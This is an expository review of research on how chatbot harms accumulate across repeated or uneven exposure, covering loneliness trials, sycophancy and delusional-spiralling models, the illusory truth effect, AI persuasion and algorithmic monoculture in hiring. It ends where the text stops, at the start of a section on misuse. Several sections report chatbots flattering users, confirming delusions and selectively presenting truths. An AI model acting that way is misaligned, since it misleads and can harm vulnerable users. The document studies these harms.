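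Adevărul's *Singurătatea nu se tratează cu AI*, a Romanian news report, describes a study that surveyed more than 2,000 people every three months for a year. People who used chatbots more were lonelier in the following period, and lonelier people were more likely to use chatbots later. In principle, this could create a feedback loop in which harm leads to more use. Dunigan Folk, one of the researchers, says that changes in chatbot use seem to have only a small effect on loneliness, and that loneliness has a similarly small effect on chatbot use. With effects this small, the loop would normally die out rather than grow.

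### Outcomes that showed no harm

Warm models did not damage mental health in Kirk and colleagues' trial. After four weeks, people who used warm models and people who used cold ones did not differ in emotional health, a combined measure of well-being, anxiety and depression (difference of zero, with a margin of error of 0.05 standard deviations). Social health did not differ significantly either. People who discussed emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they were no worse off than people who had only one session, while those who discussed politics were better off. Emotional conversations may therefore have failed to help people rather than harmed them, although this comparison was not randomized.

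Ibrahim and colleagues found that people who used a sycophantic model were less satisfied with their social lives than those who used a neutral one (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale), but they did not spend less time with other people or feel less understood by them.

Other trials compared chatbots with a different daily activity. Guingrich and Graziano, in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), assigned people to use a companion chatbot or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. They found no significant difference in loneliness, social health or effects on relationships. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a follow-up four weeks later found that the word games had been more habit-forming than the chatbot. But the trial had only 183 participants, so an effect would have to be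 roughly 0.4 standard deviations for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting it. That is four times the effect that Zhao and colleagues found during the break from AI.

UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week trial with 296 first-year university students. The Indian Express' *Can AI fix loneliness?* reports that loneliness fell by 9% among students who texted another student every day, and by 2% among those who used a supportive chatbot or wrote one sentence in a journal. The chatbot did reduce negative mood, and the researchers warn against concluding that it made anyone lonelier.

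A chatbot designed to improve well-being had better results. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a six-week trial of an app called Flourish, loneliness fell faster among American college students who had the app than among those who did not, and their positive emotions improved. The analysis included everyone who was given the app, however much they used it, so it measured the effect of offering the app. Students who opened Flourish twice counted the same as students who used it every night, so the result doesn't show how much use is best.

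## Repetition and belief: feedback against diminishing returns

A chatbot that agrees with its users can change what they say next. Someone who half suspects that the neighbours are spying may return more convinced after the chatbot calls the suspicion reasonable, and the chatbot may then agree more firmly. With this feedback, later replies add more harm than earlier ones, so harm is convex in the number of replies. But people also get used to hearing the same thing, and if the tenth assurance persuades less than the first, harm may be concave instead. The case for feedback rests mostly on mathematical models, while the case for diminishing returns rests mostly on experiments with people.

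### A rational user and a flattering bot

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, wanted to explain how people come to hold outlandish beliefs with great confidence after long conversations with chatbots. They cite almost 300 such cases, collected by the Human Line Project. The user in their model is unsure which of two things is true, for example whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. Each round of conversation has four steps:

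1. The user states a view, chosen at random according to their current belief. A user who is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous says so 70% of the time.
2. The bot looks up two facts. Each has a 3/5 chance of pointing towards the truth and a 2/5 chance of pointing away from it.
3. The bot makes one claim. With probability π it is sycophantic and makes whichever claim best supports the view the user has just stated, even if the claim is false. Otherwise it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it truthfully.
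4. The user, who assumes that the bot is impartial, updates their belief by Bayes' rule. The rule multiplies the odds of each view by how much likelier the claim would be if that view were true.

A claim that points to danger is 1.5 times as likely if vaccines are dangerous as if they are safe (3/5 divided by 2/5), so it multiplies the odds of danger by 1.5. A claim that points to safety divides the odds by 1.5. If a user starts at 50%, or odds of 1, the odds are 1.5^n after the user sees n more claims pointing to danger than to safety. The user's probability of danger reaches 98.9% when n is 11 and 99.2% when n is 12.

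Chandra and colleagues treat 99% confidence in the false view as the point at which a user might act on it, perhaps by cancelling a vaccination. If harm begins there, the twelfth message causes all of it. Linear aggregation would assign a twelfth of the harm to each message and wrongly imply that a user who stops after six suffers half of it.

The feedback comes from the first step, in which the user states a view with a probability equal to their confidence in it. If the bot is always sycophantic, a user who is 50% sure is equally likely to receive support for either view, so early replies often cancel out. After six net confirming messages, the user is 92% sure and has a 92% chance of stating the same view and receiving another confirmation. The first six net confirmations take about 11 rounds on average, and the next six take about 6.5. A bot that made claims at random would need 144 rounds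 on average to bring a user to near-certainty in either view.

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each of eleven values of π. With an impartial bot, false certainty was very rare. It was significantly more common when 10% of replies were sycophantic, and it occurred in half of all runs when every reply was sycophantic. In those conversations the truth had no influence, so users were equally likely to become certain of either view. A bot that made random claims instead of flattering ones also misled some users, but fewer than the sycophantic bot did at every value of π.

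The model also implies a tipping point. When a user is nearly certain of the false view, a sycophantic reply moves them one step further from the truth, while an impartial reply moves them back by a fifth of a step on average (3/5 minus 2/5). These effects balance when one reply in six is sycophantic. Below that rate a deluded user tends to drift back to the truth, and above it the delusion tends to sustain itself. Chandra and colleagues cite measured rates of 50% to 70% for leading models in 2025, which are above this threshold, but the threshold depends on how informative the facts are. If each fact had a 4/5 chance of pointing towards the truth, it would be three replies in eight.

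### Two remedies that help but do not cure

Chandra and colleagues first tried restricting the bot to true claims. False certainty became less common but still rose with π, because the bot could choose which truths to mention. Even when vaccines are safe, there is a 64% chance that at least one of the two facts points to danger, so the tipping point rises only to about 42% of replies. A bot with five facts to choose from would have at least one that points to danger 92% of the time.

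The second remedy was to tell users that the bot might be sycophantic, so that they estimated both π and the truth. False certainty again became much less common, but it remained significantly above the impartial baseline when 10% to 50% of replies were sycophantic. At higher rates of sycophancy, false certainty declined because a bot that nearly always agrees is easy to detect. Two people in the reported cases, Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them but kept spiralling.

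With both remedies together, false certainty still exceeded the baseline once 20% of replies were sycophantic. Informed users were more vulnerable to the truthful bot than to the one that made things up. Chandra and colleagues suggest this is because selectively presented truths show fewer signs of flattery.

### Two stable states

Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, describe belief as a quantity that changes continuously over time. Their variable H is the natural logarithm of the odds of the delusional view, so it is zero at 50% and positive when the user leans towards delusion. For a user with no initial leaning, H changes at the rate

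dH/dt = aH − 2r sinh H

The first term is the chatbot's push in whichever direction the user already leans. Its strength, a, is the product of how much the chatbot echoes the user and how susceptible the user is to flattery. The second term is the user's own tendency to return to 50%, at a speed set by r. Sinh H equals (e^H − e^(−H))/2, which is close to H when H is small and grows much faster than H when H is large.

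Near 50%, the rate of change is therefore about (a − 2r)H. If a is below 2r, any leaning fades. If a is above 2r, a small leaning grows until the second term offsets the first, and belief settles at one of two stable levels, one on each side of 50%.

When r is 0.5, the critical value of a is 1. The stable beliefs are 68% and 32% when a is 1.1, and 90% and 10% when a is 2. Reaching 99% confidence requires a to be about 11. The stable beliefs move apart gradually as a rises, so passing the critical value doesn't make an undecided user suddenly certain.

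Sudden flips occur when something else, such as outside evidence, pushes against a settled belief. Suppose a is 2 and the user has settled at 90%. Steady evidence for the objective view subtracts a constant from the rate of change. A constant of 0.8 lowers the user's confidence to 84%, and confidence returns to 90% if the evidence stops. A constant slightly above 0.9 eliminates the delusional state, and confidence falls to about 8%. Corrections can have a threshold too, so a weak correction may seem useless when a slightly stronger one would work.

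Neither model uses data from people. Chandra and colleagues chose their likelihoods arbitrarily, though they report that the general pattern doesn't depend strongly on them. Ghosh and colleagues do not estimate a or r for any real user or chatbot. Both models also assume that agreement doesn't become less persuasive with repetition. In the first model, the hundredth confirming claim multiplies the odds by 1.5, just as the first claim did.

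### Tests of feedback on people

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, tested part of the loop on 557 people. Participants had to work out the rule behind sequences of three numbers, starting with 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but people tend to guess something narrower, such as "increases by two". In each of three rounds, they saw a sequence, guessed the rule and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. A chatbot running GPT-5.1 supplied the second and third sequences. The table shows four of the five groups.

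| Sequences from the chatbot | Change in confidence, first to third round | Share who found the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen to fit the user's guess | +9.5 | 8.4% |
| Default GPT-5.1 | +5.4 | 5.9% |
| Chosen to contradict the guess | −20.6 | 14.1% |
| Random even numbers | −56.8 | 29.5% |

The default chatbot had much the same effect on people as one instructed to confirm their guesses. But it raised their confidence by only 5 points, while random evidence lowered it by 57, so in this task the chatbot did harm mainly by not showing people evidence that would have corrected a mistake. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) similarly found that a less sycophantic chatbot changed more of its users' wrong beliefs to neutral or correct ones than a more sycophantic chatbot did.

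Two chatbot sequences are too few to show whether confidence accelerates. The numbers game is also abstract, with little at stake.

Batista and Griffiths also proved that this kind of feedback can be invisible in averages. If a chatbot draws its evidence from whatever hypothesis a rational user states, each user tends to grow more confident in some hypothesis, but the average belief across users does not change. Researchers studying feedback therefore need to check whether people who start with opposite leanings move further apart.

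Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, studied 1,500 people making 30 kinds of decision, including investing, giving money away and forecasting the stock market. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then talked to a chatbot before deciding. The chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet talking to it brought the choices of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82% expected the choices to move apart.

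A version with a more sycophantic prompt brought people's choices together less, but did not push them significantly further apart than having no chat. Sycophancy therefore worked against moderation, as expected, but the information in the replies outweighed it. The chats moderated the choices of people who used AI at least weekly more than those of others, which counts against the idea that regular use makes people easier to polarize.

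This is the best evidence against feedback as the usual result of consulting a chatbot. If the first conversation moves most people away from their initial leaning, there is no reinforcement for later conversations to amplify. But each conversation was short and concerned a new decision, so users had no chance to return with a stronger version of the same belief. A sample of 1,500 people is also too small to reveal a feedback spiral that affects one user in a thousand, which would be a million people on a service with a billion users.

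### How quickly repetition loses its force

The number of messages needed to convince someone depends heavily on whether later messages have less effect. The table shows the belief of a user who starts at 50% and receives only confirming messages. The first message multiplies the odds by 1.5. Weights apply to the logarithm of the odds.

| Confirming messages | All have equal weight | The nth has 1/n of the first's weight | Each has half the weight of the one before |
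|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 4 | 84% | 70% | 68% |
| 9 | 97% | 76% | 69% |
| 12 | 99.2% | 78% | 69% |
| 27 | over 99.99% | 83% | 69% |

Reaching 99% takes twelve messages in the first case and about 47,000 in the second. In the third it never happens.

The most direct evidence comes from research on the *illusory truth effect*, people's tendency to rate a statement as truer when they have encountered it before. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, showed people trivia statements up to 27 times in one session. A week later, participants rated these statements and some new ones from 1 (not truthful) to 6 (very truthful). The average rating was 3.64 for new statements, 4.26 for those shown once, 4.78 for those shown nine times and 4.87 for those shown 27 times. The first showing added 0.62 points, the next eight about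 0.065 each, and the last eighteen about 0.005 each. With 57 participants, the differences beyond nine showings were not statistically significant.

Flattening alone would not refute Chandra and colleagues' model, because confidence levels off near 100% even when every message carries the same weight (see the equal-weight column). But the ratings levelled off well short of that. If the six-point scale is treated, crudely, as a probability from 0% to 100%, belief rose from 53% to 65% after one showing, 76% after nine and 77% after 27. If every showing had multiplied the odds by as much as the first did, nine showings would have raised belief to 99%.

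The pattern also holds outside a single session. In *The effects of repetition on belief in naturalistic settings*, Fazio, Pillai and Patel texted trivia statements to 435 people over two weeks, repeating each statement up to 16 times. Belief ratings rose with the logarithm of the number of exposures, so going from eight to 16 added about as much as going from one to two. The increase was the same for true and false statements, and spreading the repetitions out instead of sending them on consecutive days made no clear difference.

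Repetition can even reduce belief. Hassan and Barber describe an earlier experiment in which readers met the same claim up to seven times in a newspaper interview. Some readers took the repetition as an attempt to persuade them, trusted the speaker less and believed the claim less.

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) covers 182 studies with 31,184 participants. Repetition raised perceived truth by 0.37 standard deviations, after correction for the tendency of small studies to report large effects. The effect was 0.10 when people had judged a statement's truth on first seeing it, compared with 0.42 when they had done an unrelated task. Someone who asks a chatbot whether a suspicion is justified is already judging its truth, so repetition alone may affect them less than it affected people reading trivia. When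 a cue had marked statements as false, repetition made people believe them less (−0.18).

### When the arguments are new

Repeating a trivia statement adds no new reasons to believe it, whereas a chatbot can offer a new argument in every reply, which might keep later replies persuasive. The evidence suggests that returns still diminish, though less sharply than with simple repetition.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, compared a conversation with a single 200-word message on political issues. Conversations averaged seven turns and were more persuasive than the message, by 41% with GPT-4o and 52% with GPT-4.5. If each turn had persuaded as much as the message, a conversation would have been seven times as persuasive. The comparison is rough because turns and messages may differ in length.

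The amount of information in a conversation gives a better measure of dose. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested leading models both unrestricted and limited to the message length and writing speed of human debaters. The restricted AI made about 12 factual claims per conversation and moved opinion by roughly 10 percentage points. The unrestricted AI made about 37 claims and moved it by roughly 14. That averages about 0.8 points per claim for the first dozen and about 0.17 for the next 25. The restriction also changed length and speed, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of additional claims. But across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, persuasion also closely followed the logarithm of the number of claims.

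*When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) measured acceptance after each of five turns. In the control condition, acceptance was higher at later turns than at the first, but did not differ significantly between the third and fourth turns or between the fourth and fifth.

People may also learn to distrust an AI persuader. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), a chatbot or a paid human tried to steer people's answers to ten quiz questions, sometimes towards the wrong answer. On the first question, people followed Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 13 percentage points more often than they followed humans, but this lead shrank by about one point per question. The leads on the ten questions added up to about 85 points, compared with 130 if the lead had stayed at 13. The decline was significant only when Claude argued for wrong answers. After people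 had stayed confident in the right answer despite Claude's arguments, they followed its later advice 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%.

This protection depends on users recognizing a falsehood. It may not help someone whose chatbot confirms what they already believe, because they have no reason to think the chatbot is wrong.

### How long the effects last

Whether conversations build on one another also depends on how much of each conversation's effect lasts until the next one. In the 2025 political experiments, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. In the 2026 experiments, the effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. How long an effect lasts may depend on the belief, too. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026), a shift towards judging actions by moral rules partly faded by the follow-up, while a shift towards judging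 them by their consequences did not fade significantly.

Suppose that each conversation adds 10 points and 40% of the effect remains after a month. With one conversation a month, the effect is 10 points just after the first, 14 just after the second and 15.6 just after the third, and this peak levels off at about 17. With one a week, and the effect fading at the same steady rate, the peak levels off at about 52. The interval between conversations can therefore matter more than their number, even if each one persuades as much as the last.

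If the effect kept fading at that rate, about 1% of it would remain after five months, but about 15% remained in the 2026 experiments. Some of the change may therefore be close to permanent. If the lasting 1.9 points added up across conversations, ten conversations would leave a shift of 19 points, as a proportional rule predicts. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues leave to future work whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effects. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that most studies use one-off exposures, and calls for longer studies that could separate habituation from reinforcement.

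### What would decide between them

An experiment could separate the mechanisms by randomly assigning people to one, three, ten or thirty conversations about the same belief. For half of them, the chatbot would agree with whatever they currently said. For the other half, it would keep agreeing with their original view at its original strength, even if their view changed. Both halves would receive the same amount of agreement, but only the first would experience the full feedback loop. If the first half became more certain than the second, and the gap widened with the number of conversations, feedback would be the likely cause.

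Researchers would need to measure users' confidence in a belief after every reply and convert it to log odds. Equal increases would mean that each reply has as much effect as the last, and shrinking increases would mean diminishing returns. Researchers would also need to check whether users' own messages become more extreme after the chatbot agrees, because the feedback loop can't strengthen without that change.

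Even then, the answer would depend on the type of harm. If people become steadily more likely to share a false headline as they find it more believable, diminishing returns in belief carry over to the harm, and multiplying the effect of the first exposure by the number of exposures overstates the total. But people may stop taking a prescribed medicine only when they are nearly certain they should, so that harm can have a threshold even if each exposure adds less to belief than the last. In Hassan and Barber's data, a person whose ratings matched the average, and who acted only once their rating reached 4.7, would do nothing after one showing and act after nine. The number of exposures needed also depends on a person's initial belief. In Chandra and colleagues' model, a user who is already 90% sure of a false belief needs six net confirming messages to reach 99%, half as many as an undecided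 user.

*Talk2AI* (2026) contains more than 30,000 conversational turns from 770 Italian adults who took part in four waves of persuasive conversations with AI, with measures of persuasion after each session. These data could show whether later sessions change minds less than earlier ones. They are less suited to testing feedback, which requires a chatbot that follows the user's opinion instead of trying to change it.

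## The same total exposure, unevenly spread

Most trials of repeated use put everyone on the same schedule. In ordinary life some people open a chatbot once a month and others talk to it for hours a day, so some see far more of its harmful answers than others. Whether this unevenness matters depends on the shape of each person's dose-response curve and on who the heavy users are.

### What concentration does to the total

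Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 harmful answers to 1,000 people. Each person may receive ten, or 100 heavy users may receive 55 each while the other 900 receive five each. The table shows how many people would come to harm on three curves, all of which give a person with ten exposures a 1% risk.

| Risk to a person with d exposures | Shape | Cases if everyone has 10 | Cases if 100 people have 55 and 900 have 5 | Heavy users' share of the uneven cases |
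|---|---|---|---|---|
| d²/10,000 | Convex | 10 | 32.5 | 93% |
| d/1,000 | Straight | 10 | 10 | 55% |
| 0.01 × √(d/10) | Concave | 10 | 8.7 | 27% |

Jensen's inequality also applies here, with people in place of harmful requests. For a given average dose, uneven doses raise total harm when the curve is convex, lower it when the curve is concave, and make no difference when it is straight. On the convex curve, for example, moving one harmful answer from a person who receives five to a person who receives 55 lowers the first person's risk by 0.09 percentage points but raises the second person's by 1.11 points.

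For this convex curve, the size of the effect depends only on the average and variance of the doses. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, is 225 here. The average of d² equals the square of the average dose plus the variance, or 100 + 225 = 325. It would be 100 if exposure were even, so uneven exposure multiplies the harm by 3.25. For other curves, the change in average risk is approximately half the variance times the second derivative at the average dose, but the approximation is poor when doses differ this much. For the concave curve, it gives 7.2 cases instead of the correct 8.7.

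Concentrating exposure can't raise the number of cases indefinitely, because each person counts only once. The convex curve reaches 100% at 100 exposures, so if 100 people received 100 answers each, all 100 would be harmed. If ten people received 1,000 each, there would be only ten cases, the same as when everyone received ten answers.

The curve's shape also determines how many cases a limit on heavy use would prevent. If the company could stop everyone at 20 harmful answers, total exposure would fall by 35%. Cases would fall by 81% on the convex curve, 35% on the straight one and 11% on the concave one.

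### When the heaviest users are the most vulnerable

People also differ in how easily they come to harm. Suppose everyone's curve is straight, but 100 of the 1,000 people are vulnerable and have a 0.55% risk per exposure, while the other 900 have a 0.05% risk. The average risk per exposure across people is still 0.1%, as on the straight curve above.

| Who receives 55 answers instead of 5 | Cases |
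|---|---|
| Nobody (everyone receives 10) | 10 |
| The 100 vulnerable people | 32.5 |
| 100 of the other people | 7.5 |

Multiplying the average dose by the average risk per exposure gives ten cases in every row. The correct number is

cases = number of people × (average dose × average risk per exposure + covariance)

where the covariance is positive if people with higher doses also tend to have higher risks per exposure. If the most vulnerable people use the system most, the averages understate the harm even though nobody's own curve bends.

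The vulnerable heavy users produce the same 32.5 cases as the convex curve did. They have 11 times the dose of the others and 11 times the risk per exposure, so risk rises with the square of the dose when we compare the two groups. A researcher who compared heavy users with light ones would find a convex curve, even though doubling any one person's dose would only double that person's risk. A policy of stopping everyone at 20 answers would prevent 59% of cases with vulnerable heavy users, compared with 81% if each person's curve were convex.

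This also matters when applying trial results. A trial that recruited a cross-section of these 1,000 people and gave them equal doses would find a risk of 0.1% per exposure, but the risk across the exposures people actually have is 0.325%. A company that multiplied the trial's rate by its real number of harmful answers would miss more than two-thirds of the cases.

Dose and vulnerability are probably more strongly linked for some harms than for others. In the year-long survey that Adevărul described, lonelier people were more likely to use chatbots later, but the effect was small, which suggests a modest covariance for loneliness. We can infer little from this about delusions, which are rarer and may lead to much heavier use.

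### Conversations are not people

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) give the largest published count of potentially harmful conversations. They analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for disempowerment, meaning that a chatbot leads people to false beliefs, to value judgments that aren't really their own, or to actions that conflict with their values. A language model rated each conversation for disempowerment, from none to severe.

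A conversation was rated severe for "reality distortion potential" if Claude had confirmed a delusion or made something up. About 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076%, or roughly 1,140 in the sample) received this rating, which describes what could happen to a user. Signs that a user had actually taken on a distorted belief appeared in 0.048% of conversations. That figure is probably too low, because people who act on a chatbot's advice often don't return to report it.

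Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential. These could involve 76,000 people having one each, or 7,600 people having ten each. If each conversation counts as one exposure, the convex curve above gives 7.6 cases for the first group and 76 for the second. The concave curve gives 240 and 76, and the straight one gives 76 for both. The rate per conversation is the same throughout, so we can't use it to choose between the estimates.

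Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that they did not follow users from one conversation to the next. Adding account numbers to a random sample of conversations would not fully solve this problem. Suppose a person has ten severe conversations in a week and the sample contains 5% of all conversations. The sample has a 40% chance of including at least one of the ten, but only a 9% chance of including two or more. Nearly four-fifths of such people who appear in the sample would therefore appear only once. To measure repetition, researchers would need to sample people and examine all of their conversations.

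A single conversation can also contain many exposures. In one group of severe cases, Claude repeatedly confirmed, over 30 to 50 exchanges or more, users' beliefs that others were persecuting them.

The same people may be involved repeatedly. In its summary of the research, Anthropic says the patterns most often involve users who repeatedly seek guidance on personal and emotional decisions. Users also gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential more often than to others, so they may well return. But Anthropic gives no per-user figures, and it says its safeguards work mainly on individual exchanges and may miss patterns that develop over time.

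Exposure is uneven across topics. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of use. If conversations were independent, someone who had ten about relationships and lifestyle would have about a 57% chance of at least one with this potential, compared with less than 10% for someone who had ten about software development.

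The study also found that disempowerment potential was more common when users showed signs of vulnerability, attachment or dependence. Among conversations with this potential, signs of actual disempowerment were more common when those factors were more severe. Vulnerable people may therefore receive more bad replies and be more easily swayed by each one. However, the same model rated both the user's condition and the danger of the replies from the same transcript, so an alarming conversation could have scored high on both.

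OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of the users active in a given week show signs of psychosis or mania. This estimate does count people, but it doesn't show whether they are the same people each week. Over a year, the share would be 0.07% if the same people showed these signs every week, and 3.6% if different people did each week and the user base stayed the same.

Data on heavy users are also limited. In the month-long trial by Fang and colleagues, the heaviest user spent more than five times as long on ChatGPT each day as the average participant. If risk rose with the square of time spent, that person would have 28 times the risk of someone with average use. The trial set a minimum daily time for everyone, so use outside the trial probably varies more.

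### The argument over concentrated misinformation

In *Misunderstanding the Harms of Online Misinformation*, Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024) reviewed the evidence and concluded that most people see little false or inflammatory content, and that exposure is concentrated in a small fringe strongly motivated to look for it. They argue that public debate exaggerates both the average person's exposure and the role of algorithms in it.

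Concentrated exposure could do less or more harm than the same total spread evenly. People who seek out false stories may already believe them, in which case the hundredth story changes little and the curve is concave. But if repeated exposure eventually leads a few people to commit violence or refuse medical treatment, the curve is convex and the fringe accounts for most of the harm. Budak and colleagues recommend holding platforms accountable for exposure among the heaviest consumers, where they think the risk of real-world harm is greatest.

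One reply is that the finding depends on what counts as misinformation. Allen, Watts and Rand (2024) compared Facebook posts about vaccines that fact-checkers had flagged as false with unflagged posts that encouraged doubts about vaccines. They estimated that the unflagged posts reduced people's intention to get vaccinated 46 times as much in total, mainly because far more people saw them. Counting only the flagged posts would have shown a small, concentrated problem and missed a larger one spread thinly over many people.

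Another reply is that the fringe can harm people who never saw the content. Someone who refuses a vaccine can infect others, so more people can be harmed than were exposed.

### The same mistake at every institution

Harm can be concentrated even when nobody uses a system heavily. If a person applies to ten employers that all use the same model, one mistake about that person can produce ten rejections. Researchers call reliance on the same or similar algorithms *algorithmic monoculture*.

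Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, give an example in which three companies each wrongly reject two of ten excellent candidates. If all three reject the same two, those two get no offers. If each rejects a different pair, six people get one rejection each and everyone still gets at least two offers. Either way, there are six wrongful rejections and each company has a 20% error rate.

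They then looked for such overlaps in commercial systems that recognized speech, facial emotions or the sentiment of a text. On one set of spoken commands, three systems failed on 22%, 26% and 47% of recordings. All three failed on 12.9% of recordings, compared with the 2.7% expected if their failures were independent. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) proposes the ratio of these two figures as a measure of how much failures fall on the same people. The ratio was nearly five for this dataset and above one in all eleven datasets.

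Improving one system did little for the people every system got wrong. Cases that all the competing systems got wrong made up 27% of the errors a system could have fixed, but only 10% of those it did fix. The average error rate can therefore fall while some people are no better off.

Independence is a difficult standard to meet, however, because some recordings are hard for any listener. People also share mistakes. When Toups and colleagues compared models with dermatologists on images of skin disease, the dermatologists' successes and failures overlapped more than the models' did.

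Buying models from different companies offers only partial protection. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. The overlap was greater between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. All the models are now old, but this pattern gives no reason to expect better models to make more varied mistakes.

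*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions. Any forecasters would show some of this correlation, because a surprising event makes everyone wrong in the same direction. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors. Kim and colleagues' figures are therefore better evidence that models share particular mistakes.

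Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants for similar jobs. If the firms ranked people at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. If all the firms used the same model, 75% would get none, because every firm would interview the same people. Some of those left out may have been unsuitable for the jobs.

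### Evidence from real job applications

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses the records of about 4 million applications to 156 employers. All the employers screened applicants with models from one company, pymetrics. The models scored people on how they played a set of online games and recommended against 42% of applications on average. Employers were unlikely to consider those applications further.

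Among people who applied for four positions, 10% received no recommendation. If the four decisions had been independent, each at the average rejection rate, 3% would have received none. Among people who applied for ten, 4% received none, compared with about 0.02% by the same calculation. This comparison is rough because some positions were harder to get than others, but Bommasani and colleagues adjusted for that and still found significantly more people rejected from every position than chance would produce.

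They also ran 939 applicants through 495 of the models. Every applicant received a recommendation from at least 52 of them. But if people applied to a realistic range of positions, they would need 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions were independent.

For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues used an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. Complete rejections in that experiment were about as common as they would be if the companies had decided independently. But the researchers had designed the applications to be equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, so human recruiters judging them separately would also tend to reject some of the same people. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the overlap comes from sharing a vendor,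 and the data don't show how many of the rejections were mistakes.

### Whether shared models leave more people with nothing

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that shared models don't increase the number of people without jobs. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten people go without a job whether the firms use one algorithm or 90. Even if the firms rank candidates identically, once the first firm hires its top choice, the next firm can hire the candidate ranked second. Monoculture changes who misses out, but Hedden and Raghavan see no general reason to think it excludes disadvantaged groups more often.

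Simulations by Kim and colleagues support part of this argument. When each firm had one job to fill, applicants who found work got jobs they liked better if all the firms used the same model. The most desirable applicants received several offers and could choose among them.

The argument depends on the number of places being fixed. A speech recognition system can understand any number of people, and any number of patients can receive a correct diagnosis, so shared errors there do leave more people with nothing. The pymetrics screening had no fixed number of places either, because the models recommended everyone who scored above a cut-off. Hedden and Raghavan accept that a shared algorithm excludes more people here, but reply that passing a screening stage is often worth little to someone who doesn't get the job.

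A shared model can also do harm without concentrating it on anyone. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, consider two firms that each hire one person in turn. If they share a ranking, the second firm gets the runner-up on a list whose errors have already affected the first choice. A separate ranking would assess the remaining candidates independently. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under certain conditions, each firm does better by using a more accurate shared algorithm whatever the other does, yet both would do better if neither used it. The loss may be small. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates an upper limit on the loss in a related model of hiring and finds no grave risk to overall welfare.

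### The first wrongful rejection and the tenth

Suppose a qualified person applies to ten employers, each of which wrongly rejects 20% of qualified applicants. The expected number of wrongful rejections is two, whether or not the employers share a model. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject the applicant is about one in 10 million. If they all use the same model, it is 20%. Multiplying the expected number of wrongful rejections by an average harm gives the same estimate of total harm in both cases.

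For someone who needs only one job, nine rejections and an offer may be little worse than one rejection and nine offers, but a tenth rejection would leave the person without work. Toups and colleagues say that the difference between no acceptances and one usually matters more than the difference between one and two. *Picking on the Same Person* likewise argues that harm has a threshold, reached when a person is shut out everywhere.

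The tenth rejection does more harm than the first only because the other nine employers also said no. A rejection does almost no harm to someone who already has a good offer. The relevant measure of exposure is therefore the number of rejections relative to the number of chances, which a company can't calculate if it knows only its own decisions.

Harm can keep growing after a person has been shut out. Bommasani and colleagues cite research linking long unemployment to lost savings and worse physical and mental health, and note that repeated rejection may make people stop looking for work. Someone who gives up after five rejections loses the chance of being hired by a sixth employer, so for that person the fifth rejection may do the most damage.

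How long the harm lasts also depends on whether the same people lose out each time. Hedden and Raghavan point out that a good algorithm would change its rankings as people gain experience or qualifications. They also show that using different algorithms doesn't guarantee that different people lose out. If one firm ranks three candidates A, B, C and another ranks them C, B, A, the firms hire A and C. If both rankings reverse the next year, the firms hire A and C again, and B still has no job.

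The pymetrics system updated its assessments of applicants more slowly than Hedden and Raghavan assume. It stored each person's game results and reused them for any application within the next 330 days. An applicant who played badly once could therefore have that result count in every application for most of a year, however much their qualifications had improved.

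## Misuse that needs several pieces of help

Someone planning a cyberattack may need every stage of the plan to work, so help with one stage may be worth little unless the same person also gets help with the others.

### Stages that must all succeed

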